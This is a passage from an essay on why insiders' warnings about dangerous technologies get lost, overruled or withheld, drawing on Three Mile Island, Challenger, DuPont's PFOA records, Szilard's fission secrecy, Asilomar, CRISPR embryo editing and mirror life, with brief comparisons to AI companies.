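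A stock-market listing removes more of the company's control. After any initial ban on sales expires, former employees can sell their shares without the company's permission, and those who have become rich have less to fear from offending it. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta have long been in this position because shares in Alphabet and Meta trade publicly. But current employees still have shares that they will receive only if they stay, and a listing lets them see within minutes how a colleague's warning has affected the share price. American law also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this protection, introduced in 2002, had led more employees to speak up.

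### When warning pays

Some people gain by raising an alarm. Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who exposed a fraud were more likely than similar colleagues at the same publication to move to a better job. Erin Brockovich, one of the few outsiders in Beri and Baker's sample, received $2.5 million from the settlement over the pollution she helped expose, and went on to a career as a clean-water campaigner. A prominent AI researcher who warns of catastrophe can likewise expect invitations, interviews and perhaps funding. These rewards come long before anyone knows whether the warning was correct, so they encourage false alarms as much as true ones.

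A warning can also suit an employer. An AI company that says its model is dangerously capable is also telling customers that it is capable, and a large company may find strict safety rules easier to meet than a small rival would. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of fear-mongering that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Playing down the danger also suited Meta, which was giving its own models away at the time.

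Experts who speak up risk accusations about their motives. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to handle novel risks, warns that people with interests at stake may attack the character and motives of those who give warnings. Researchers can expect critics to call their warnings advertising if they keep their shares in the company, or the product of a grudge if they give them up.

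## Why warnings fail to leave organisations

Experts who decide to speak usually tell a manager first, so a warning often has to pass through the organisation before outsiders can act on it. It may get lost on the way, a manager may overrule it, or the company may keep it secret. The public hears nothing in any of these cases, but each has a different cause, and different records could have exposed the danger earlier.

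### A warning lost between departments

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did 18 months later.

The operators misjudged the problem because they relied on a gauge that showed the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. As steam escaped through the stuck valve at the top of this tank, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil, which pushed more water up into the tank. The gauge therefore showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought they had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes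 they realised that the valve was open and shut off the line. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and no serious harm followed.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that operators at other plants might make the same mistake. On 1 November 1977 he wrote to seven managers, proposed instructions on when operators could safely turn off the pumps, and asked what they thought. The only written reply said that the Davis-Besse operators had acted as their training required.

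Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, was more forceful. On 9 February 1978 he wrote to James Taylor, the manager of licensing, that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the reactor's core and damaged the fuel. A week later Dunn revised the proposed instructions after talking to the department that dealt with customers, and thought the matter was settled. But in August Donald Hallman of that department asked another manager, Bruce Karrasch, whether the instructions might cause a different problem by filling the whole system with water. Hallman waited months for a clear answer, and the company sent nothing to the plants.

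On 28 March 1979, 13 months after Dunn wrote his memo, a relief valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running at nearly full power at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators trusted the level gauge and cut back the pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox had decided that Dunn was wrong. Hallman's question was sensible, but it had no deadline, and several people could assume that somebody else was dealing with it.

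The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that both the company and the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions. James Creswell, one of the regulator's inspectors, had worried about Davis-Besse for more than a year, but was able to raise his concerns with two of its commissioners only six days before the accident.

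### A warning overruled before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the joint and destroy the shuttle. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design that year and in two further memos, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

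By 1985 some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. An inspection that June showed that in one joint, near a booster's nozzle, the main ring had never sealed and hot gas had begun to eat into the backup. In a *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (31 July 1985, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center), the engineer Roger Boisjoly told Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if a main ring failed in the same way between two segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He wrote that a failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order".

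The memo was marked as internal and went to Robert Lund and four other people, according to the transcript in Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009). Boisjoly asked for a team to fix the seals rather than a halt to flights. Thiokol announced such a team three weeks later, but it struggled to get help from other departments. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report on the team's progress with the word "HELP!" He had come to believe that the company should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

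On 27 January 1986 the engineers learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest launch so far, a year earlier, had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the main rubber ring in two of the joints between segments. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal a gap. That evening the engineers presented their charts to Marshall's managers by telephone, and Lund recommended not launching below 53°F.

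George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. He said the shuttle might have to wait until April to launch under it.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

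Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers were expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. Lund said he realised only days later that the requirement had been reversed. The engineers could not have met that standard. Boisjoly had no figures for the size of the danger, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of Challenger's six joints between segments did not fail, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified that the data were not conclusive, but that they suggested danger and the forecast temperature was far outside anyone's experience.

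Marshall's managers did not pass the concern on to the people in charge of the launch. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the risk of losing the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings, and later said that the issue was one for his own level of management, which had resolved it. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

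Thiokol's engineers did technically raise an alarm, because they warned Marshall, a separate organisation that could have stopped the launch. But Marshall was hardly an outsider, since it had managed the boosters from the start and had approved every flight with damaged rings.

### The chart that nobody drew

The engineers' evidence was stronger than they realised. The night before the launch, the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings. These included one at 53°F and one at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. As Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains, the damage on the warm flight undercut Thiokol's argument, and the statistician Edward Tufte later argued that the engineers should have shown the results of every flight.

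| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. This makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because the commission chose the temperature dividing cold flights from warm ones after the accident. The data show that cold made damage more likely, but not how likely a damaged joint was to fail completely. Even without knowing that, it was clear that launching at around freezing was a bad idea.

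Thiokol had also tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The backup ring had to seal within about a third of a second of ignition to be much use. The results therefore cast doubt on the backup even in mild weather, which made them harder to use as an argument against this particular launch.

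### Did the managers conform or gamble?

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* to describe how people gradually accept a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. The table gives the erosion in millimetres, for rings about 7 mm thick.

| When | What engineers found | What managers did |
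|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring by 1.3 mm | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two more joints | Accepted it, because they predicted at most 2.3 mm and a ring missing 2.4 mm had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Soot past the main ring in four joints on the coldest flight | Called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature at the top-level review |
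| June 1985 | Erosion of 4.3 mm in a nozzle joint, and damage to the backup ring | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

Each decision is easier to understand in light of the one before it. By 1984 the question was whether the erosion would stay below 2.4 mm, rather than why the rings were eroding. Some of the damage came from a safety check in which technicians forced air into the joint to test the seals before a flight. This could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through. As NASA raised the air pressure in two stages, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the check could cause damage, but they kept the higher pressure because it tested the rings more reliably.

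Vaughan argues that the managers were following the ordinary rules of their workplace. She first suspected that they had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded from the records that they had followed them. A waiver, for example, was an official procedure. People at NASA also expected arguments to be backed by numbers, so Boisjoly's observation that the soot was blacker after the cold flight had little influence. If Vaughan is right, the managers could approve the launch without thinking that they were risking seven lives.

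The managers may instead have known the danger and gambled because delay was costly. NASA had acknowledged in its own list of critical parts since December 1982 that a leak could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Feynman described the decisions as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each successful flight became a reason to accept the risk again. Mason's remark about hats also suggests that he knew how the engineers would answer.

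In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers were much closer, as NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

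Feynman suggested that managers' estimates of the shuttle's reliability differed from engineers' either because managers might have exaggerated it to secure funds, or because they might have believed their own figure, having communicated so badly with their engineers. Managers could have been gambling knowingly only if they privately accepted a risk closer to 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights could not have shown who was right, since even a 1 in 100 risk per flight leaves a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row.

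Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better. Thiokol's engineers had repeatedly supported flying with some erosion, and Boisjoly himself testified that certain tests had made him comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. The evidence from the last night is more mixed, because the managers heard a clear recommendation not to launch and changed the standard of proof. But Hardy promised, with many people listening, that he would not overrule Thiokol, which is unlikely behaviour for someone determined to launch despite the risk. The managers may have come to treat the lack of proof that the joint would fail as evidence that it was safe.

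The two readings suggest different remedies. Harsher penalties might deter a manager who knowingly gambles, but they would do little to stop one who believes the fault is normal. That manager needs someone from outside to ask why the rings are eroding at all.

### Findings that DuPont and 3M kept to themselves

PFAS are a family of long-lasting chemicals that repel oil and water. DuPont bought one of them, PFOA, from 3M, called it C8, and used it to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 documents from 1961 to 2006 with the published research on these chemicals. The lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained the documents by suing DuPont.

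| Date | What the companies learned | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Teflon chemicals enlarged rats' livers at low doses | Published nothing about it |
| 1970 | C8 was "highly toxic when inhaled" | Published nothing about it |
| 1980–81 | Two of eight babies born to exposed workers had eye or facial defects | Told staff they knew of no birth defects caused by C8 |
| 1990–91 | C8 caused testicular tumours in rats | Drafted a press release denying known ill effects at the levels detected |

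Two babies out of eight is a small sample. About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect, so chance alone would produce two or more among eight births roughly 2% of the time. That doesn't prove that C8 was the cause, but it was a good reason to investigate, especially since 3M had found eye defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont had at least noticed the hazard, because it moved women away from the chemical, though it told its staff that this was a precaution and that it knew of no harm.

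In 1978 a DuPont doctor found that raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, were nearly four times as common among workers near Teflon as among workers elsewhere. DuPont sent the samples to two laboratories, whose results broadly agreed but which defined "normal" differently. The company adopted the more permissive definition and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. Someone who read only that conclusion would not have known that it depended on which laboratory's definition DuPont used.

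The companies published some of what they knew. In 1980, 3M's medical director reported in print that workers had raised levels of these chemicals in their blood, but concluded that the workers had suffered no ill effects. Outside scientists could therefore learn that the chemicals built up in people, but they did not see the most worrying evidence that the chemicals might be harmful. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (2026) adds that 3M researchers had found PFAS in fish in the 1970s, and that the companies did little to investigate the risks further.

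American law has required companies to report evidence of substantial risks from their chemicals since the 1970s. In 1991 DuPont still said it did not need to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about C8, also known as PFOA, because it knew of no health hazard. The agency learned about much of the evidence only in 2001, some 20 years after the findings about the babies, when Bilott, the lawyer for a farmer near the plant who had sued DuPont, sent regulators the documents. The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004. In 2011 a scientific panel funded by a legal settlement began reporting that C8 was linked to diseases in people, including kidney and testicular cancer.

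Gaber and colleagues estimate that the companies had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before similar findings became public. They also make the less cautious claim that the industry knew C8 was toxic 40 years before the public health community did, but this compares short-term poisoning, the subject of the 1970 document, with the diseases the panel studied in people who had been exposed for years. The documents are a small collection that a lawyer gathered to win cases against DuPont, so they may omit evidence in the company's favour. Even so, they leave little doubt that DuPont withheld important findings. An earlier paper, *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* (2019), cites other industry documents that describe a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

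The oil company Exxon is a less clear case of concealment, because its scientists published many of their global warming projections in journals and governments could read similar forecasts elsewhere. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked the projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. On average these predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Between 63% and 83% of them proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison, and they were as good as the projections of independent scientists. But the public did not know that Exxon's own experts agreed with the outside forecasts, while the company stressed the uncertainty in its advertisements and through its executives.

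### Records that would have exposed the dangers earlier

Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. A list of these failures, available to every plant that used the same design, would have given operators a reason to suspect the valve, though it would not have explained the misleading gauge. A register of unanswered safety questions, with a named person and a deadline for each, would also have shown that Hallman was still waiting for a reply.

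Marshall already had a register of this kind, and it failed. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had requested this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." According to Russell, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request. A register that only insiders can see, whether at a rocket maker or an AI developer, is better at preventing problems from being forgotten than from being closed under pressure.

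The most useful additional record for Challenger would have been a short statement of the engineers' objections, attached to the launch recommendation and sent to everyone who had to approve it. In its final message, Thiokol called the evidence on temperature inconclusive but did not mention that its engineers still opposed the launch. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of them were opposed. That is easy to say after a disaster, but he could not have claimed ignorance if he had received such a statement. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report the launch constraint to Aldrich's level. If it had, Aldrich would have had to ask why Mulloy kept waiving it.

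With C8, the useful records were the animal studies and the workers' medical results, and DuPont decided whether they were serious enough to report. A rule that laboratories send every toxicity result straight to the regulator would have removed that choice. The penalty for withholding results was also small. DuPont settled the EPA's case for $16.45 million, including $6.2 million for environmental projects. That was about six days' revenue from C8, which brought in about $1 billion a year at the time.

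## Cases in which developers warned early

In a few fields, researchers warned of danger while their technology was still confined to laboratories. Nuclear physicists did so in the 1930s, geneticists in 1974 and 2015, and synthetic biologists in 2024. By contrast, DuPont was already selling Teflon and NASA was already flying the shuttle when their doctors and engineers found signs of danger, so any warning threatened something that earned money or prestige.

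### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard began warning other physicists about nuclear chain reactions by 1935, two years after he thought of them. He proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard expected many people to find this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering. They also disliked secrecy. Szilard had patented the idea to control how people used it, and had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, but the physicists suspected he had patented it for money.

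In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium nuclei could split. If each split released enough neutrons to cause more, a bomb might be possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely. When the physicist Leo Szilard suggested keeping the research secret, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if they might die of it. They disagreed at least partly about how likely a danger must be to justify a warning, rather than about the physics.

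On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing, but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers.

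By early April the plan had nearly succeeded. Two prominent British physicists supported it, Niels Bohr had agreed to go along, a group in Washington had promised to cooperate, and the editor of *Physical Review* was helping. Only the French had not agreed. Joliot replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because a news release had wrongly reported that Americans had already published the same discovery. Szilard explained the mistake, but Joliot decided to publish anyway.

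Joliot's team believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared losing credit for their discoveries, and therefore the money to develop nuclear power. And they didn't expect everyone to keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The person most willing to warn had no job and little standing, and Weart thinks the team might have taken the pact more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

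On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split nucleus. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Szilard had feared this. He could not simply warn the public, because the German government would then have learned that a bomb might work.

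Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually told him to keep it secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The American government had declined to organise censorship itself, but in June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, which withheld the sensitive ones.

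Breit's scheme made it easier for scientists to withhold their papers by promising eventual publication with the original date, so that they would keep the credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who could not publish. The timing probably mattered too, since the German army was then defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

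### The Franck Report

By 1945 the fear of a German bomb had gone, and some of the project's scientists in Chicago worried about what their own government would do. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Szilard was one of its seven authors. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before United Nations representatives, and then seeking international control of nuclear weapons. It warned that there would otherwise be an arms race in which other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

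The seven finished their report on 11 June, eight weeks before Hiroshima. A government committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. He also argued that if the bomb was not used in this war, the world would not know what to expect in the next one. Stimson may never have seen the report. On 16 June the committee's scientific advisers said they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

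Szilard then organised a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago and 67 at the project's Oak Ridge site. Neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before the bombing. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

The Franck Report went to the government that was building the bomb, so it was not strictly an alarm. It failed much as the engineers' memos before the Challenger launch did. The public could not read it until May 1946, and then only with cuts. *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that the censors removed political passages as well as technical ones. They crossed out one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only from an original copy. In it, the scientists worried that other nations might come to regard the United States as a "nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is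 not quite certain of the word "nascent".

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on the staff there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and carry the virus's genes with them. Berg asked other scientists for their views, and that autumn he postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli* (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

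Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. In a 2008 essay, Berg wrote that he had nevertheless deferred the experiments until he could be sure there was no risk at all. At a meeting on laboratory viruses in January 1973, however, the Yale researcher Francis Black said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that those who died might be people who had no part in the research or in the fame it brought.

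The danger became more general in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer described at a conference an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different species. Two researchers in the audience asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them. The academy turned to Berg, and on 18 July 1974, 13 months after Boyer's talk, his committee called on scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines.

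Scientists kept to the moratorium, and about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to end it. They argued fiercely, and Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to drop it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers said courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement themselves. The next morning, all but four or five voted to resume work under safeguards, which included using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory.

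A day later an NIH committee adopted the conclusions as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. This made the agreement enforceable, because a scientist who broke the rules could lose a grant. But the scientists had made the decision largely on their own. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, had asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

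The feared epidemics did not happen, and the NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. According to AI Impacts, Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that caution was sensible because they had no data. In 2015 he said that his committee's members had privately thought there was probably little or no risk, although nobody could say it was zero.

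The alarm therefore looks false in hindsight, but it may still have been worth raising. If the precautions could have averted harm 10,000 times greater than the burden they imposed, they were worthwhile even if the chance of that harm was only 1 in 10,000. The burden included several years of restrictions as well as a seven-month pause, and Berg was judging his own decision. Still, the alarm did not ruin his career, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

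### Editing human embryos

In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley showed that CRISPR, a system bacteria use against viruses, could be turned into a simple tool for editing genes. If someone used it to edit an embryo, which scientists call germline editing, the child could pass the changes on to later generations.

Doudna and others met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss the dangers of using CRISPR to create edited babies. Two months later, in *A Prudent Path Forward*, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) asked scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to do so, even in countries where it might be legal, while governments and scientists discussed the implications. CRISPR might cut DNA in the wrong place, and even a correct edit might have unexpected effects. Researchers had already edited the germlines of mice and monkeys, but nobody had announced an edited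 human pregnancy. The first known edited babies were born more than three and a half years after the paper appeared.

Several of the 18 authors had a financial stake in gene editing. Doudna had co-founded two gene-editing companies, and George Church of Harvard had co-founded one of them. But these companies worked on crops and medical treatments. A treatment can edit a patient's cells without changing an embryo, so holding back from germline editing probably cost them little.

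The Hastings Center notes that the authors avoided the word "moratorium". David Baltimore, who helped organise Asilomar, later told Science News Explores that the word suggests firm rules, which he thought unsuitable for a fast-moving science. In December 2015 an international summit that he chaired concluded that no proposed use yet met the conditions to go ahead. In early 2017 a committee of the American national academies wrote that trials "might be permitted" in future under strict criteria.

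By then He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was preparing a trial. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and offered to edit a gene in their embryos so that their children would resist the virus. Twin girls were born in October 2018. The experiment had little medical justification, because washing the sperm, which his team also did, already prevented fathers from passing on HIV. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither girl received the exact mutation he had intended. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

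He Jiankui had told others about the plan. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing before the news broke, according to *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019). The table covers five of them.

| Person | What he learned | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged him to get proper approval; called the pregnancy "quite an achievement" |
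| William Hurlbut, bioethicist at Stanford | That He wanted to try it | Tried repeatedly to dissuade him |
| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The plan, in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics, and approached investors |
| Matthew Porteus, doctor and gene-editing researcher at Stanford | In January 2018, that an ethics panel had approved the plan | Criticised him for at least half an hour and assumed he would stop |
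| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to He's company | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected in writing and asked not to be kept informed |

*American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that Mello also remained an adviser to the company. None of the 60 is known to have alerted the public. The story came out only because the journalist Antonio Regalado found an entry in a Chinese clinical trial register.

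If each of the 60 had independently had even a 5% chance of going public, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one did. Their decisions were clearly not independent. Some supported the experiment, some only suspected it, and others probably assumed that somebody closer to it was responsible for speaking up. Those who explained their silence said they had been unsure what He intended (Kofler, 2019, *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*). There was also no obvious place to report a foreign colleague. Porteus and Hurlbut did not realise that the trial had already begun, and Stanford later cleared them and Quake of wrongdoing.

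Silence was more serious for those who knew in January 2018, when there was still time to stop the embryo transfer that produced the twins. Anyone who learned of the pregnancy in April could no longer have prevented that transfer, although raising an alarm could still have prevented another.

The same community had warned about germline editing in general in 2015. That warning was much easier to give, because 18 people shared the responsibility and accused nobody. A warning in 2018 would have meant betraying a confidence and possibly ending a colleague's career, on incomplete evidence.

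Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, argues that leading scientists share the blame because they failed to set clear enough limits. He Jiankui did tell the organisers of a 2018 summit that he had complied with all the published criteria. But Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped to write both the 2015 call and the 2017 report, doubts that a stricter statement would have stopped him. Her view seems more plausible, since he ignored Chinese guidelines from 2003 that had already ruled out implanting edited embryos. Those guidelines were not legally binding, though, so a binding law might have worked.

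### Mirror life

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms, some of which chemists can already make.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or break it down. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not multiply in it, and other microbes might struggle to digest it. If it found enough usable nutrients, it might spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists also published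 a technical report of about 300 pages that set out each step of this argument.

One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that goal. Others were immunologists and ecologists, who could judge what such a cell would do outside a laboratory.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It asked scientists not to make one, and funders not to support attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. It did not object to mirror-image molecules in medicines, which may be useful because the body breaks them down slowly. Its recommendations therefore did not threaten most commercial research.

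Other institutions responded within months. In February 2025, participants in a meeting at Asilomar marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference urged that nobody create mirror life. Scientists, funders and officials discussed the risks at further conferences in Paris and Manchester that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. These recommendations are not legally binding. Scientists also disagree about how early research should stop. For example, a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could help manufacture medicines but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

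Nobody knows whether the warning about mirror bacteria is correct, and if scientists heed it nobody will find out, because the only direct test of whether a mirror bacterium would spread is to release one. Berg's committee, by contrast, could learn from later experiments that it had been too cautious.

### What the early cases have in common

The table compares these cases with four in which insiders warned late, only privately or not at all. The entries are rough judgements. "Tenure" means that the people best placed to warn had secure university jobs.

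| Case | Product in use? | Money at stake | Who did the work | Concrete mechanism of harm? | Funder able to enforce restraint? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1939 | No | Little | A few laboratories | Yes | No | Some, but not Szilard |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Little | A small field | Yes | Yes, the NIH | Many |
| Germline editing, 2015 | No | Some | Many laboratories | Yes | Not across borders | Many |
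| Mirror life, 2024 | No | Little | A few laboratories | Yes | Largely | Many |
| Asbestos | Yes | A lot | Manufacturers | Yes | No | No |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | A lot | A few companies | Yes | No | No |
| Challenger | Yes | A lot | One contractor and NASA | Yes | Yes, but NASA wanted to launch | No |
| C8 (PFOA) | Yes | A lot | Two companies | Partly | No | No |

The early cases differ most clearly in that nobody was yet selling the dangerous technology. They also involved less money, but this is largely the same difference, since a product on sale usually brings in money. Before a product is sold, a researcher who warns about it has less to lose, and society can act more easily. Berg's committee asked laboratories to postpone some experiments, whereas acting on a warning about leaded petrol in the 1930s would have required changes to millions of cars.

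Being able to explain how the harm would happen does not distinguish the two groups, because Thiokol's engineers could explain exactly how cold rubber might destroy the shuttle. Such an explanation may still help persuade others. The size of the expert community doesn't distinguish them either, since only two companies held most of the knowledge about C8.

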